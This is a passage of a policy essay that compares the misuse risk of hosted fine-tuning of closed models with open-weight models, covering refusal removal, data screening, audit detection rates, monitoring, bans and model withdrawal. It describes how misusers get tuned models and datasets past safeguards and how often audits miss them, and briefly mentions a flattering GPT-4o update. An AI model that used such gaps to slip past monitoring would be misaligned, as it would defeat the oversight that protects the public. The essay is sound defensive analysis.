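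Z.ai recognised the danger and held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is a short wait for a misuser who has just lost access to a hosted service, and once the weights were released, Z.ai could no longer decide who used the model.

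Anyone who wants to tune a model has to choose a base model, collect examples, run the training and check the result. The computing is the easy part for small models. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists one company's price for tuning Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, as $0.44 per million tokens from July 2026. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens trying to restore filtered biology knowledge to models of nearly that size. That much training would cost about $130 at this price. Training on ten examples like those that removed refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than a cent.

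Huynh, whose employer sells computing and so competes with that company, estimates that renting the processors directly would cost between a quarter and half as much for small models. The saving matters little to someone who tunes one model and then uses it for months. Renting directly also takes more skill, because the user has to set up the training software and diagnose failed runs.

Collecting examples is usually harder. To teach a model a skill, the user needs tasks that are difficult enough to be instructive and a reliable way to score the attempts. Wallace and colleagues had both for gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's best training methods, and still barely improved its hacking. This obstacle makes tuning for skill less attractive on any model, open or closed, because a customer of a hosted service has to collect the same examples. If a host rejects a misuser's dataset, the misuser can reuse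 it to tune an open-weight model, perhaps after changing its format.

Some open-weight developers also publish a base version of their model, from before it was trained as an assistant. This version has no refusal training to remove, but it doesn't follow instructions well. The user has to train it to be helpful, and can leave refusals out of the training examples.

### Companies that tune open-weight models

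Some companies tune open-weight models for their customers, so an excluded user doesn't need their own hardware. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, sells such a service, called Tinker. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it became generally available on 12 December 2025. In *Tinker*, the company announced that there was no longer a waiting list and anyone could sign up.

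On the same day, the company added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model that very few people could tune on their own equipment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* has since listed 22 models, from Llama 3.2 1B, which would run on a cheap laptop, up to Kimi K2.5. At least five are base versions. The list also includes gpt-oss-120b, which Wallace and colleagues tuned for their worst-case test.

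Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) bars Tinker customers from using the service for anything unlawful, fraudulent or, in the company's judgement, harmful. Customers must give accurate account details, may not hide their identity, and must confirm that they are not on an American sanctions list or in a country under comprehensive sanctions. The company can suspend an account immediately if it sees a security risk, and can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

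How well this works depends on how closely the company monitors its customers. Tinker's terms give it the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor use and customers' data, by machine or by hand. They don't require new customers to prove who they are. Giving a false name breaks the rules, but that may not deter someone planning a crime. The company may well check more than the terms require, and payment details identify most customers to some extent. Still, anyone assessing how much safety Tinker adds should not assume that the company inspects every dataset.

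The terms also allow customers to download the weights of certain open models, including their own tuned versions, and run them elsewhere. Hosted fine-tuning of a closed model never allows this. Thinking Machines Lab can stop misuse at the upload or during training, but closing an account does not stop a customer from using a tuned model they have already downloaded.

Thinking Machines Lab has an open-weight model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in July that customers could tune it on Tinker and that the full weights were available from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The company's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to those weights, including modified copies, wherever anyone runs them. It forbids using them for cyberweapons or for weapons that could cause mass casualties, and it forbids removing the model's safety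 measures for a prohibited purpose. The policy may give the company grounds to sue a misuser it can identify, but it doesn't help the company find one who runs Inkling on a private machine.

If Tinker refuses a customer, that person can download most of the same models and tune them elsewhere, though this is harder when the model is large. A gaming computer is enough to tune a model with 8 billion weights, but tuning Kimi K2 Thinking would require a cluster of data-centre processors and the knowledge to use it, or another company willing to do the work.

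A company that tunes large open-weight models for anyone reduces the value of restricting closed models, because it raises $p_b$, the chance of success with the best alternative, for people who lack hardware and skill. If such companies screened their customers carefully, an unskilled person whom a closed developer had refused would be left with a small tuned model or a large untuned one. Screening would barely affect a group that can rent and run its own cluster.

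### Which models do misusers choose?

It is easier to establish what misusers could do than what they do. Kapoor and colleagues gave the example of people who tune open image models to make sexual images of real individuals. These people have a clear reason to tune, because a general-purpose image model usually can't produce a private individual's likeness until it is trained on a few photographs of that person.

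People who misuse language models may have less reason to fine-tune them, because GLM-5.3 already has much of the skill they might want, at least for hacking, and its safeguards are easy to get past. This is an inference from tests, though, and doesn't establish which models they choose.

Published cases of misuse are likely to give a distorted picture of which models criminals use. The developer of a closed model can examine the accounts it bans and describe what their owners were doing. A model run on a private machine leaves the developer no such records, and investigators may find only the phishing email or malware, with no sign of which model wrote it. A count of known cases could therefore make closed models look more popular with criminals than they are.

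The closest group to misusers with good data is legitimate developers. In Mozilla's survey, half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open models and 21% only closed ones. Switching can't be very difficult for people who already use both. Developers choose models partly on price and quality, but misusers also have to consider how likely they are to get caught. That should push careful criminals towards models they can run themselves, even weaker ones, whether or not a closed developer offers tuning.

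This evidence isn't enough to estimate $g$, the share of blocked misusers who give up, but it suggests that $g$ depends on what they want. Someone who wants help with hacking can get a lot of it from GLM-5.3 by opening an account with a provider, so few serious users will give up because a closed developer won't tune a model for them. A refusal is more likely to stop someone who needs to tune a large model and can't do it alone, provided that companies that tune open-weight models also refuse.

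## What a host can monitor and withdraw after a model has been tuned

Stanford HAI's January 2024 brief described tunable closed models as "much closer" to open ones in risk, and elsewhere described the risks as the same. Its two main reasons were that removing refusals was as cheap and easy on OpenAI's service as on downloaded weights, and that no existing safeguard was guaranteed to prevent this.

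Both points were fair, but they don't make the risks equal. A safeguard that stops half of all misusers doesn't guarantee safety, but it raises $d$, the share of misusers whom the host stops, from zero to a half. For someone running downloaded weights on a private machine, $d$ is zero. Stanford HAI acknowledged that closed models might eventually be easier to protect, though perhaps with less privacy if companies had to inspect all their customers' data. Hosts now do much of this inspection. The difference in risk between open-weight and closed models depends on how well each control works.

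### Identity checks

A host can ask customers who they are before they upload anything, and for ordinary accounts this check can be simple. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises businesses that build products on its models to make users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit or ID card reduces risk further.

OpenAI can't easily tell a business's users apart. A company might tune a model and put it in an app with thousands of users, but OpenAI receives all their requests from one account. It therefore recommends, but doesn't require, that businesses attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stays the same for each user without revealing their name.

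OpenAI's checks are much stricter for its specialist hacking models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval applies only to a particular person or service, organisation, project and model. Proof of identity isn't enough to get a specialist model, and customers of GPT-6 Cyber must also list the network addresses they will send requests from. A host could set similar conditions for tuning a frontier model instead of refusing everyone.

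Even a strict check can fail if someone planning misuse works for a real company or steals an approved customer's login. Some facts about a customer are also hard to verify quickly. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

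### Screening the training data

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check of the customer's file before training starts. The check covers violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and fairness. If the file contains material above a set severity in any category, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails this way.

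Those categories would not cover the hacking exercises or virology papers that someone planning misuse might upload to teach a model new skills. The document is about GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Microsoft may well screen for more today. Research has shown that people can get harmful training data past this kind of screening.

Screening also blocks some honest customers. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected clean training files as unsafe without explaining why. Another said they had spent time and money on a dataset that was blocked a month later. These customers may have missed a real problem in their data, so their complaints don't give a false-alarm rate, but they suggest why a host might hesitate to make its filters stricter.

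### Testing the tuned model

After training, the host can test what the model does, even if the training data looked harmless. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm that OpenAI tests for, including threats, hate, propaganda, self-harm instructions and advice on committing illicit acts. If the model fails too many examples in any category, OpenAI blocks its deployment. Microsoft's software simulates a conversation with the tuned model and counts harmful replies in the same four categories it uses for the training data.

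Both companies tell the customer which categories the model failed. This helps an honest customer who has made the model less safe by accident, but it also gives some guidance to someone who intends to misuse it. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict on whether the model can be deployed. That protects customers' privacy but leaves investigators with less evidence if someone later misuses the model.

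These tests mostly measure whether a model is willing to produce harmful text, so they are less suited to detecting added skill. A model that a customer has trained on security exercises could become better at breaking into computers and still refuse every question about self-harm or shoplifting. To notice the change, a host would need to run capability tests like those Wallace and colleagues used on gpt-oss. It would still have to decide whether the customer had a good reason to want the added skill, as a security company might.

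The results can also be inconsistent. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer said that a tuned version of GPT-4.1 mini had failed OpenAI's tests, although an earlier run with the same data and settings had passed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to stop this, which suggests the fault was more in the tests than in the customer's model.

### How often does an audit catch a harmful model?

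Neither Microsoft's nor OpenAI's documentation gives detection rates for these checks. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini measured how well an AI agent could perform such checks. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to the training data, the original model and the tuned model, and asked it to rate the risk from 0 to 10. They chose Sonnet because safeguards on the more capable Claude Opus 4 made it refuse to handle some of the material.

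The team used OpenAI's service to make 13 tuned models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight were harmful, made using attacks from earlier research, and had got past the existing defences. The other five were harmless. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools.

A host using this method must pick a risk score above which it rejects a model. A lower cut-off catches more of the harmful models but also rejects more of the harmless ones. The table gives the share of harmful models the agent caught at two false-alarm rates.

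| What the agent could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions and the standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and a test adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of the previous row, a summary of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

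The agent achieved almost nothing when it could only ask the tuned model questions. It did much better when it could read the tuning data first and choose its tests accordingly. A host can do this because the customer uploads the data to its servers. An investigator who finds a tuned open-weight model online usually has the model but not the data.

The best detection rate, 56.2%, is uncertain because each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one mistaken rejection. If the host accepts no false alarms, the full set of tools catches just 6.2% of harmful models, while a smaller set, without the summary and the code, catches 45.3%. Adding only the summary to the smaller set caught 4.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that more tools did not always improve the results.

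The figure could be too high or too low for a real service. The attacks were difficult, and someone who uploads openly harmful text should be easier to catch. Sonnet 4 is also well behind today's models. But misusers who knew about the auditor could adapt to it, and the experiment covered only supervised tuning. Some of the false alarms may not have been mistakes, since harmless training data can weaken refusals and the agent sometimes detected this.

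A 1% false-alarm rate still creates a lot of work when misuse is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one tuning job in 1,000 is malicious. Among 100,000 jobs, the audit would flag 56 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 5% of the flagged jobs would be malicious, so automatically banning every flagged customer would be unfair. But a large company could review about a thousand flagged jobs by hand, which is far less work than reviewing all 100,000.

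### Monitoring the model in use

Once a tuned model is in service, the host can use classifiers to check each request and answer. OpenAI describes such a system for GPT-5 that classifies requests by risk. If a customer organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

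Someone who already knows what to ask could do a lot in seven days, but OpenAI can act faster against individual users who have a safety identifier. It can hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and the user receives nothing if the request fails them. If OpenAI is highly confident that someone has broken its rules, it blocks that identifier from its models completely. It currently focuses on suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

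OpenAI monitors its cyber models separately. If it detects suspicious activity above certain thresholds, it may suspend access for seven days while it reviews the case. OpenAI admits that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research, and lets customers appeal if they need access back sooner. False alarms could be a particular problem with tuned models, because a company that tunes a model for security testing will use it for that, and much security testing looks like an attack.

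OpenAI doesn't offer tuning of GPT-5 or its cyber models, so its safeguards for those models are evidence of what a host could do for a tuned frontier model. Running the same classifiers around a tuned model should be technically straightforward. But these safeguards don't show how closely OpenAI watches the older models that customers have tuned.

Classifiers also miss some attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, governments and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But Anthropic wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that someone will probably find universal ones eventually.

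For this reason Anthropic also relies on detecting successful attacks afterwards, which requires records. It keeps data from customers' use of Fable 5 for 30 days, and concedes that this policy strains its relations with them. Stanford HAI anticipated this loss of privacy. OpenAI instead offers some organisations "zero data retention". For those customers it adds measures that act on individual requests, presumably because it has fewer records to review.

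Thirty days of records may not be enough to piece together a slow operation. Misuse is also hard to recognise when a person spreads it over several accounts or hosts and each part looks innocent. Companies can share warnings, but a host normally sees only its own traffic.

### Bans and fixes

If monitoring reveals misuse, the host can close the account. For example, OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists to find suspicious accounts, assesses the flagged accounts in context, and can revoke their access to its services.

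A ban is weak if the banned person can return under another name. OpenAI warns businesses that blocking one of their users won't be effective unless they also prevent that user from opening a new account. At the audit's detection rate of 56.2%, someone who tried to tune a harmful model once from each of three new accounts would have an 82% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts were independent. They would not be, since a sensible host would recognise a dataset it had already rejected.

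A ban sets back someone who has tuned a model more than it does an ordinary user. Microsoft, for example, doesn't let customers of one hosted service download their tuned models, so a misuser who loses the account also loses the model. To replace it, they have to get the data past screening, pay for the training and pass the tests again.

Hosts can also repair a safeguard without removing any customers. When a host updates a classifier that runs outside the model, the update protects every tuned version immediately. Repairs to the model's weights are harder to apply to models that are already tuned. OpenAI's customers tune a dated version of a model, such as the GPT-4.1 of 14 April 2025, so a later version with better refusals probably does nothing for a model they have already tuned. Stanford HAI suggested repeating the base model's safety training after the customer's fine-tuning. That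 could restore some refusals, but it might also undo part of the customer's fine-tuning.

### Do the controls add up?

A misuser has to get past all of the controls, so several weak ones can be fairly strong together. If the controls fail independently, and the first stops a share $d_1$ of misusers, the second a share $d_2$ of those who remain, and so on, the total share stopped is

$$d = 1 - (1-d_1)(1-d_2)\cdots$$

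An audit that catches 56% of misusers and monitoring that catches half of the rest would together stop 78%, well over the 60% needed to break even in the earlier worked example. The 50% rate for monitoring is invented because none of the hosts has published one.

Assuming independence is optimistic, because a person skilled enough to get past the audit is more likely than average to get past the monitoring too. In the worst case, monitoring catches only people the audit had already caught, and the total stays at 56%. The share of successes the host prevents could be lower still, as in the earlier example with skilled misusers.

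Stanford HAI's claim therefore looks too strong as a judgement of overall risk in late 2026, even if it was right about refusals. A host that uses all these controls can detect a meaningful share of misuse, even of the kinds researchers designed to be hard to detect, but nobody can apply them to weights on a private machine. The claim is still close to true for a host that only runs a four-category filter and never checks the model again.

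### Withdrawing a hosted model

All the controls so far depend on the host recognising a particular misuser or bad model. Revocability, the host's ability to withdraw a model or one customer's access to it, also helps when the host discovers it misjudged the risk across all customers.

Withdrawal can be selective. A host that trains a small adapter for each customer can delete one without disturbing the others. It can stop offering tuning of a model but keep selling ordinary access, or remove the base model and all its tuned versions. It can also restore an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which outside evaluators found was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI responded by restoring the previous version.

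Hosts routinely withdraw tuned models, but too slowly to reduce marginal risk. OpenAI retires tuned models along with their base model. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, but can act faster if safety or legal compliance requires it. GPT-4.1 will have been in service for 21 months when it retires in January 2027, although an open-weight model surpassed it within about six weeks of its release.

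A host can withdraw a model very quickly in an emergency. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the Commerce Department was treating access to a hosted model as an export that required a licence. Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing both models for all users.

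The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added new safeguards. Customers got the models back on 1 July, after 19 days without them. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

A host could cut off access to fine-tuned models in the same way, although these models were not fine-tuned. The episode is good evidence that a host can end access within hours, even to a product with hundreds of millions of users, but weaker evidence that a host would choose to, since Anthropic objected to the order. It argued that the reported jailbreak was narrow and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. A company that doubts the danger and earns money from the model may take weeks to decide to withdraw it.

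The withdrawal was also indiscriminate, and customers could not have planned for it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models. A model that can suddenly become unavailable is itself a risk for businesses. One benefit of open-weight models, according to UK AISI, is that their providers can't change or retire them.

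### How much loss does withdrawal prevent?

A simple formula gives the value of being able to withdraw a model. Let $q$ be the probability that a tuned model turns out to cause harm, and $L$ the loss it then causes each month. Let $T$ be the number of months until the host withdraws it, and $g$ the number of months until open-weight models match it. (The letters $q$ and $g$ stood for other things in earlier formulas.) The expected loss that the hosted model adds is

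$$q \cdot L \cdot \min(T, g)$$

The formula uses the smaller of the two times because the added loss stops at whichever event comes first. If the host withdraws the model, misusers can no longer use it. If an open-weight model catches up, they could cause the same loss without the host's model, so any later loss no longer counts as added.

Suppose a tuned model has a 10% chance of causing losses of $10 million a month, and open-weight models will match it in four months. If the host withdraws it after one month, the expected added loss is 0.1 × $10 million × 1, or $1 million. If the host could never withdraw it, the expected added loss would be 0.1 × $10 million × 4, or $4 million. Withdrawal therefore prevents three-quarters of the expected added loss.

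UK AISI estimated the gap for hacking at four to seven months, so a host has a lot to gain by acting within a month but may gain nothing if it takes five. By the same formula, OpenAI's ordinary retirement dates have little effect. For GPT-4.1, $T$ is 21 months and $g$ was about one and a half months, at least in general ability.

$T$ starts when the customer first uses the harmful model, so it includes the time the host takes to notice the problem, investigate it and decide what to do. Switching the model off is quick compared with these steps, so the June withdrawal doesn't show that $T$ could be less than a day. Better monitoring can make revocability more valuable by shortening the time it takes to notice a problem.

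The host may never notice some harmful models at all. If it misses a share $u$ of them, the expected added loss becomes

$$qL[(1-u)\min(T,g) + ug]$$

With $u$ at 30%, the total in the example is $1.9 million instead of $1 million, and more than half of the $1.9 million comes from models the host never noticed. At that level, finding more of those models would help more than acting faster on the ones the host does find.

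Withdrawal also can't undo past harm or recall outputs that people have saved. Someone who used the tuned model to write malware still has the malware. Saved outputs can even preserve some of the model's ability. OpenAI's guide to supervised tuning recommends training a smaller model on a large model's outputs so that the smaller one performs similarly on a specific task. A misuser could train an open-weight model this way.

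If losses after withdrawal continue at a share $r$ of their former rate until open-weight models catch up, the host adds $qLr(g-T)$ in losses. If $r$ is a quarter and every harmful model is withdrawn after a month, the total is $1.75 million. The formula also assumes that harm is spread evenly over time, which suits fraud or repeated hacking but is misleading for a single catastrophic act, because withdrawing the model a day too late prevents none of the damage. The ability to withdraw a model therefore protects least against someone who needs its help only once.

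### Weights that nobody can withdraw

Taking down an open-weight model's files doesn't affect the copies that people already have. *Open Technical Problems* contrasts OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update with its release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI had later discovered a serious danger in gpt-oss, it could have published a warning or a safer successor, but it could not have recalled the copies already downloaded.

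An open release has no $T$ in the formula. The added loss continues until another open-weight model of the same ability appears, and even then the original stays in circulation. A government can't do much about this either. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

A developer that releases a model in stages can keep some of the advantages of hosting, and can still cancel the open release, until it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems* describes staged deployment as a way to give limited access first, look for unexpected uses, and change the safeguards or the release plan before publication.

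Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a short version of this. So was the 12-day gap between Moonshot AI launching Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers and its deadline for publishing the weights. Z.ai's delay gave others time to react. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

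Two weeks is enough to run a set of tests and fix an obvious problem, but it is probably too short to learn how people misuse a model in practice, because its first users are still finding out what it can do. Anthropic keeps 30 days of customer data to study jailbreaks of Fable 5, and can keep improving its safeguards for as long as it hosts the model. A staged release also protects people only if the developer is willing to withhold the weights, and both Chinese companies had announced that they would release them.

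## How the answer changes as the gap widens or closes

The longer open-weight models take to match a closed model, the more its host achieves by withdrawing it or never offering to tune it. In the earlier worked example, 300 misusers would choose the hosted service, each had a 5% chance of success with the tuned closed model, and the host stopped 60% of them. The table keeps those numbers and changes only $p_b$, the misusers' chance of success with the best alternative.

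| | Narrow gap | Earlier example | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with the best alternative ($p_b$) | 4.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Successes without the service | 13.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Share the host must stop to break even, if stopped misusers give up | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Extra successes if stopped misusers give up | −7.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Extra successes if they turn to the alternative | 0.6 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

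When the gap is narrow, even weak monitoring is enough to break even, provided that the people the host catches give up. When the gap is wide, the host would have to catch nine in ten, but the best audit that Egler and colleagues tested caught 56% of harmful models.

Nobody knows what share of stopped misusers give up, but the gap determines how much this matters. Setting the earlier formula for a mixture of the two groups to zero gives the share $g$ at which the service breaks even:

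$$g = \frac{(1-d)(p_c - p_b)}{d\,p_b}$$

With the narrow gap, about 7% of stopped misusers must give up for the service to avoid adding harm, so it reduces harm if one in ten gives up. In the earlier example, all of them must give up. With the wide gap, the formula gives 600%, which is impossible, so the service adds harm whatever the stopped misusers do.

Monitoring also prevents more misuse when the gap is wide. If stopped misusers turn to the alternative, catching another 30 of the 300 misusers prevents 1.35 successes when the gap is wide and 0.15 when it is narrow.

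A narrow gap is still bad overall. Hosted fine-tuning adds little harm in that case only because misusers already succeed 13.5 times without it, compared with 1.5 times when the gap is wide.

A misuser can also fall back on the untuned closed model, which limits how low $p_b$ can go. Once open-weight models are a worse alternative than that model, widening the gap further does not make hosted tuning riskier.

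The wide and narrow columns can describe the same closed model at different dates. A developer could refuse to host fine-tuning of a new model until open-weight models catch up. Hosts that offer only older models for tuning do something close to this, though possibly for other reasons.

### Dangerous thresholds between the two frontiers

An average gap can mislead when a harm requires a certain level of capability. Suppose the best tuned closed model scores 174 on some scale and the best tuned open-weight model scores 166. Hosted tuning then matters a great deal for a harm that requires a score of 170, but hardly at all for one that requires 160 or 180. Even a one-point gap would matter if the required score fell inside it.

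The gap also varies by subject, and it exceeds the general average in visual reasoning as well as cybersecurity. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

In July 2026, a clear threshold in hacking ability separated the best closed models from the best open-weight ones. The leading American models could take full control of a target in ExploitBench's browser tasks, but Kimi K3 could not.

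Thresholds in hacking can also depend on how much an attacker spends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study of how long a hacking task models can complete, measured by the time a human would need. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trailed closed models by about 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long.

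The time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when researchers raised its token budget from two million to ten million, a gain that would take about ten months at the usual rate of progress. If open-weight models gain as much from a bigger budget, an attacker willing to pay five times as much per attempt could make up for the whole lag on some tasks. Once the open-weight model is over the threshold, it makes no difference that someone with a closed model could spend more too. The gain may be smaller for open-weight models, since GLM-5.2 stalled partway through UK AISI's simulated network.

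The threshold is much harder to place in biology. UK AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other capabilities, and nobody seems to have published a comparable lag for biology. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the best models of mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage at the central laboratory tasks, which suggests that the threshold for that kind of help was then beyond both open-weight and closed models. Today's closed models may have passed it. If so, hosted tuning of these models could add a great deal of risk, even though open-weight models are only months behind in general ability.

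### What defenders can do with a delay

If open-weight models will reach a dangerous level of capability anyway, restricting hosted fine-tuning only delays misusers. The value of that delay depends partly on what defenders do in the meantime.

Take a misuser who plans a single attack and is willing to wait for a model that makes it possible. Let $\tau$ be the number of months until an open-weight model can do so. If nobody improves any defences in that time, the attack is just as likely to succeed when it comes, and the restriction has achieved only a postponement. If defenders instead fix half of the remaining weaknesses every $h$ months, and the chance of success falls in proportion, the delay reduces it by the share

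$$1 - 2^{-\tau/h}$$

If open-weight models trail closed ones by six months and defenders fix half of the remaining weaknesses every three months, they will have fixed 75% by the time open-weight models catch up. If fixing half takes them a year, they will have fixed 29%. With a two-month gap, the figures are 37% and 11%. Against someone who attacks every month, a delay is useful even if defenders do nothing, because it prevents the attacks that person would have made during the gap.

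UK AISI argues for measuring the gap because of this preparation time. In April 2026 it saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It therefore considered preparation more urgent, and backed the UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice to invest in basic security and AI-enhanced defences. It also said that its figure of four to seven months could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. GLM-5.3 nearly repeated Mythos Preview's jump within about five months.

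Some defenders used those months well. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla, one of the organisations, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both the stronger models and its team's better methods for directing them.

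A host that lets strangers tune a frontier model can end this preparation time early if an attacker gets past its checks. But refusing everyone would also block defenders who might want to tune the model on their own software. The host could avoid this by approving defenders individually, as OpenAI does for its hacking models.

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this window an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she observes that the best models cost more and more to train, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government worried about who leads the field can watch a handful of huge computing clusters, but one worried about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, would have to watch ever more people with ever cheaper hardware. Toner thinks trying to block access permanently would be both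 ineffective and highly invasive.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, and she values the current practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow later. They can also forecast a dangerous capability sooner, for example by testing how much a model helps novices, so that defenders start earlier. Refusing to host fine-tuning has no direct effect on when an open-weight model catches up, so it mainly keeps the buffer from ending early.

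Others had also argued for preparing society instead of relying on control. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling who gets a capability becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argued that attempts to stop the spread of AI are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint.

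The blogger Scott Alexander has a different reason for accepting open-weight models, at least for now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he estimated that closed models were about six months ahead and would probably keep that lead. On the risk of AI systems seizing power, he argues that if closed models were safe and open ones dangerous, the closed ones would have those six months to warn people and plan a response.

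Alexander's argument about misuse by humans relies more on politics than on the gap. He thinks the public resists precautions but reacts strongly to a first disaster. He argues that criminals might do billions of dollars of damage with open-weight models, but that governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He expects something similar with bioterrorism, because AI should make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and a small attack would be enough to alarm governments.

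The main weakness of this argument, which he acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there might be no attempted attack between those two levels. But he expects attacks to become more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks the hacking alone would get people's attention. A late ban would also leave existing downloads in circulation. Waiting for a warning before reacting suits hosted tuning much better, since a host can withdraw a tuned model after the first serious incident.

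### When defences take longer than the gap

Finding and fixing a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the update. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, because some people update slowly. That delay could take up most of a four-to-seven-month gap.

Fixes can also help attackers, because they reveal where the flaws were. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, without access to the source code, turned 21 fixes for the core of Windows into 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. If defenders use their preparation time to publish thousands of fixes, anyone who hasn't installed them may be worse off than before.

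Firefox had one of the best-prepared teams, but months after the April clean-up, the open-weight GLM-5.3 broke into all six versions that Ament and colleagues tested. Preparation lowered the risk for Firefox, since attackers might otherwise have had more flaws to choose from, but it did not remove that risk. Many organisations are in a weaker position. In The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics in a week.

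Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's models tried to break into its systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but Papadatos calls this overstated. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn says Project Glasswing and a similar programme, Daybreak, have done a lot of good, but warns that almost anyone with some savings can now run GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, day and night.

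Biological defences vary even more in how long they take to put in place. Toner, who says she is not an expert in the field, lists screening of orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and a universal flu vaccine. A government could buy masks within a few months but could not count on getting a universal flu vaccine in that time, since researchers have already spent decades looking for one.

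Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, or the changes too hard, to prevent enormous damage. She also notes that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, giving defenders no warning from the frontier. A restriction can still help when defences are slow. In the formula above, a six-month gap removes 29% of the risk from a single patient attacker even if the defence takes a year, a reduction that would be worth having for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

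### What widens or narrows the gap

Governments can influence computing power more directly than the other causes of the gap. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where the strongest open-weight models come from. Chinese developers have partly made up for this by renting American chips in other countries.

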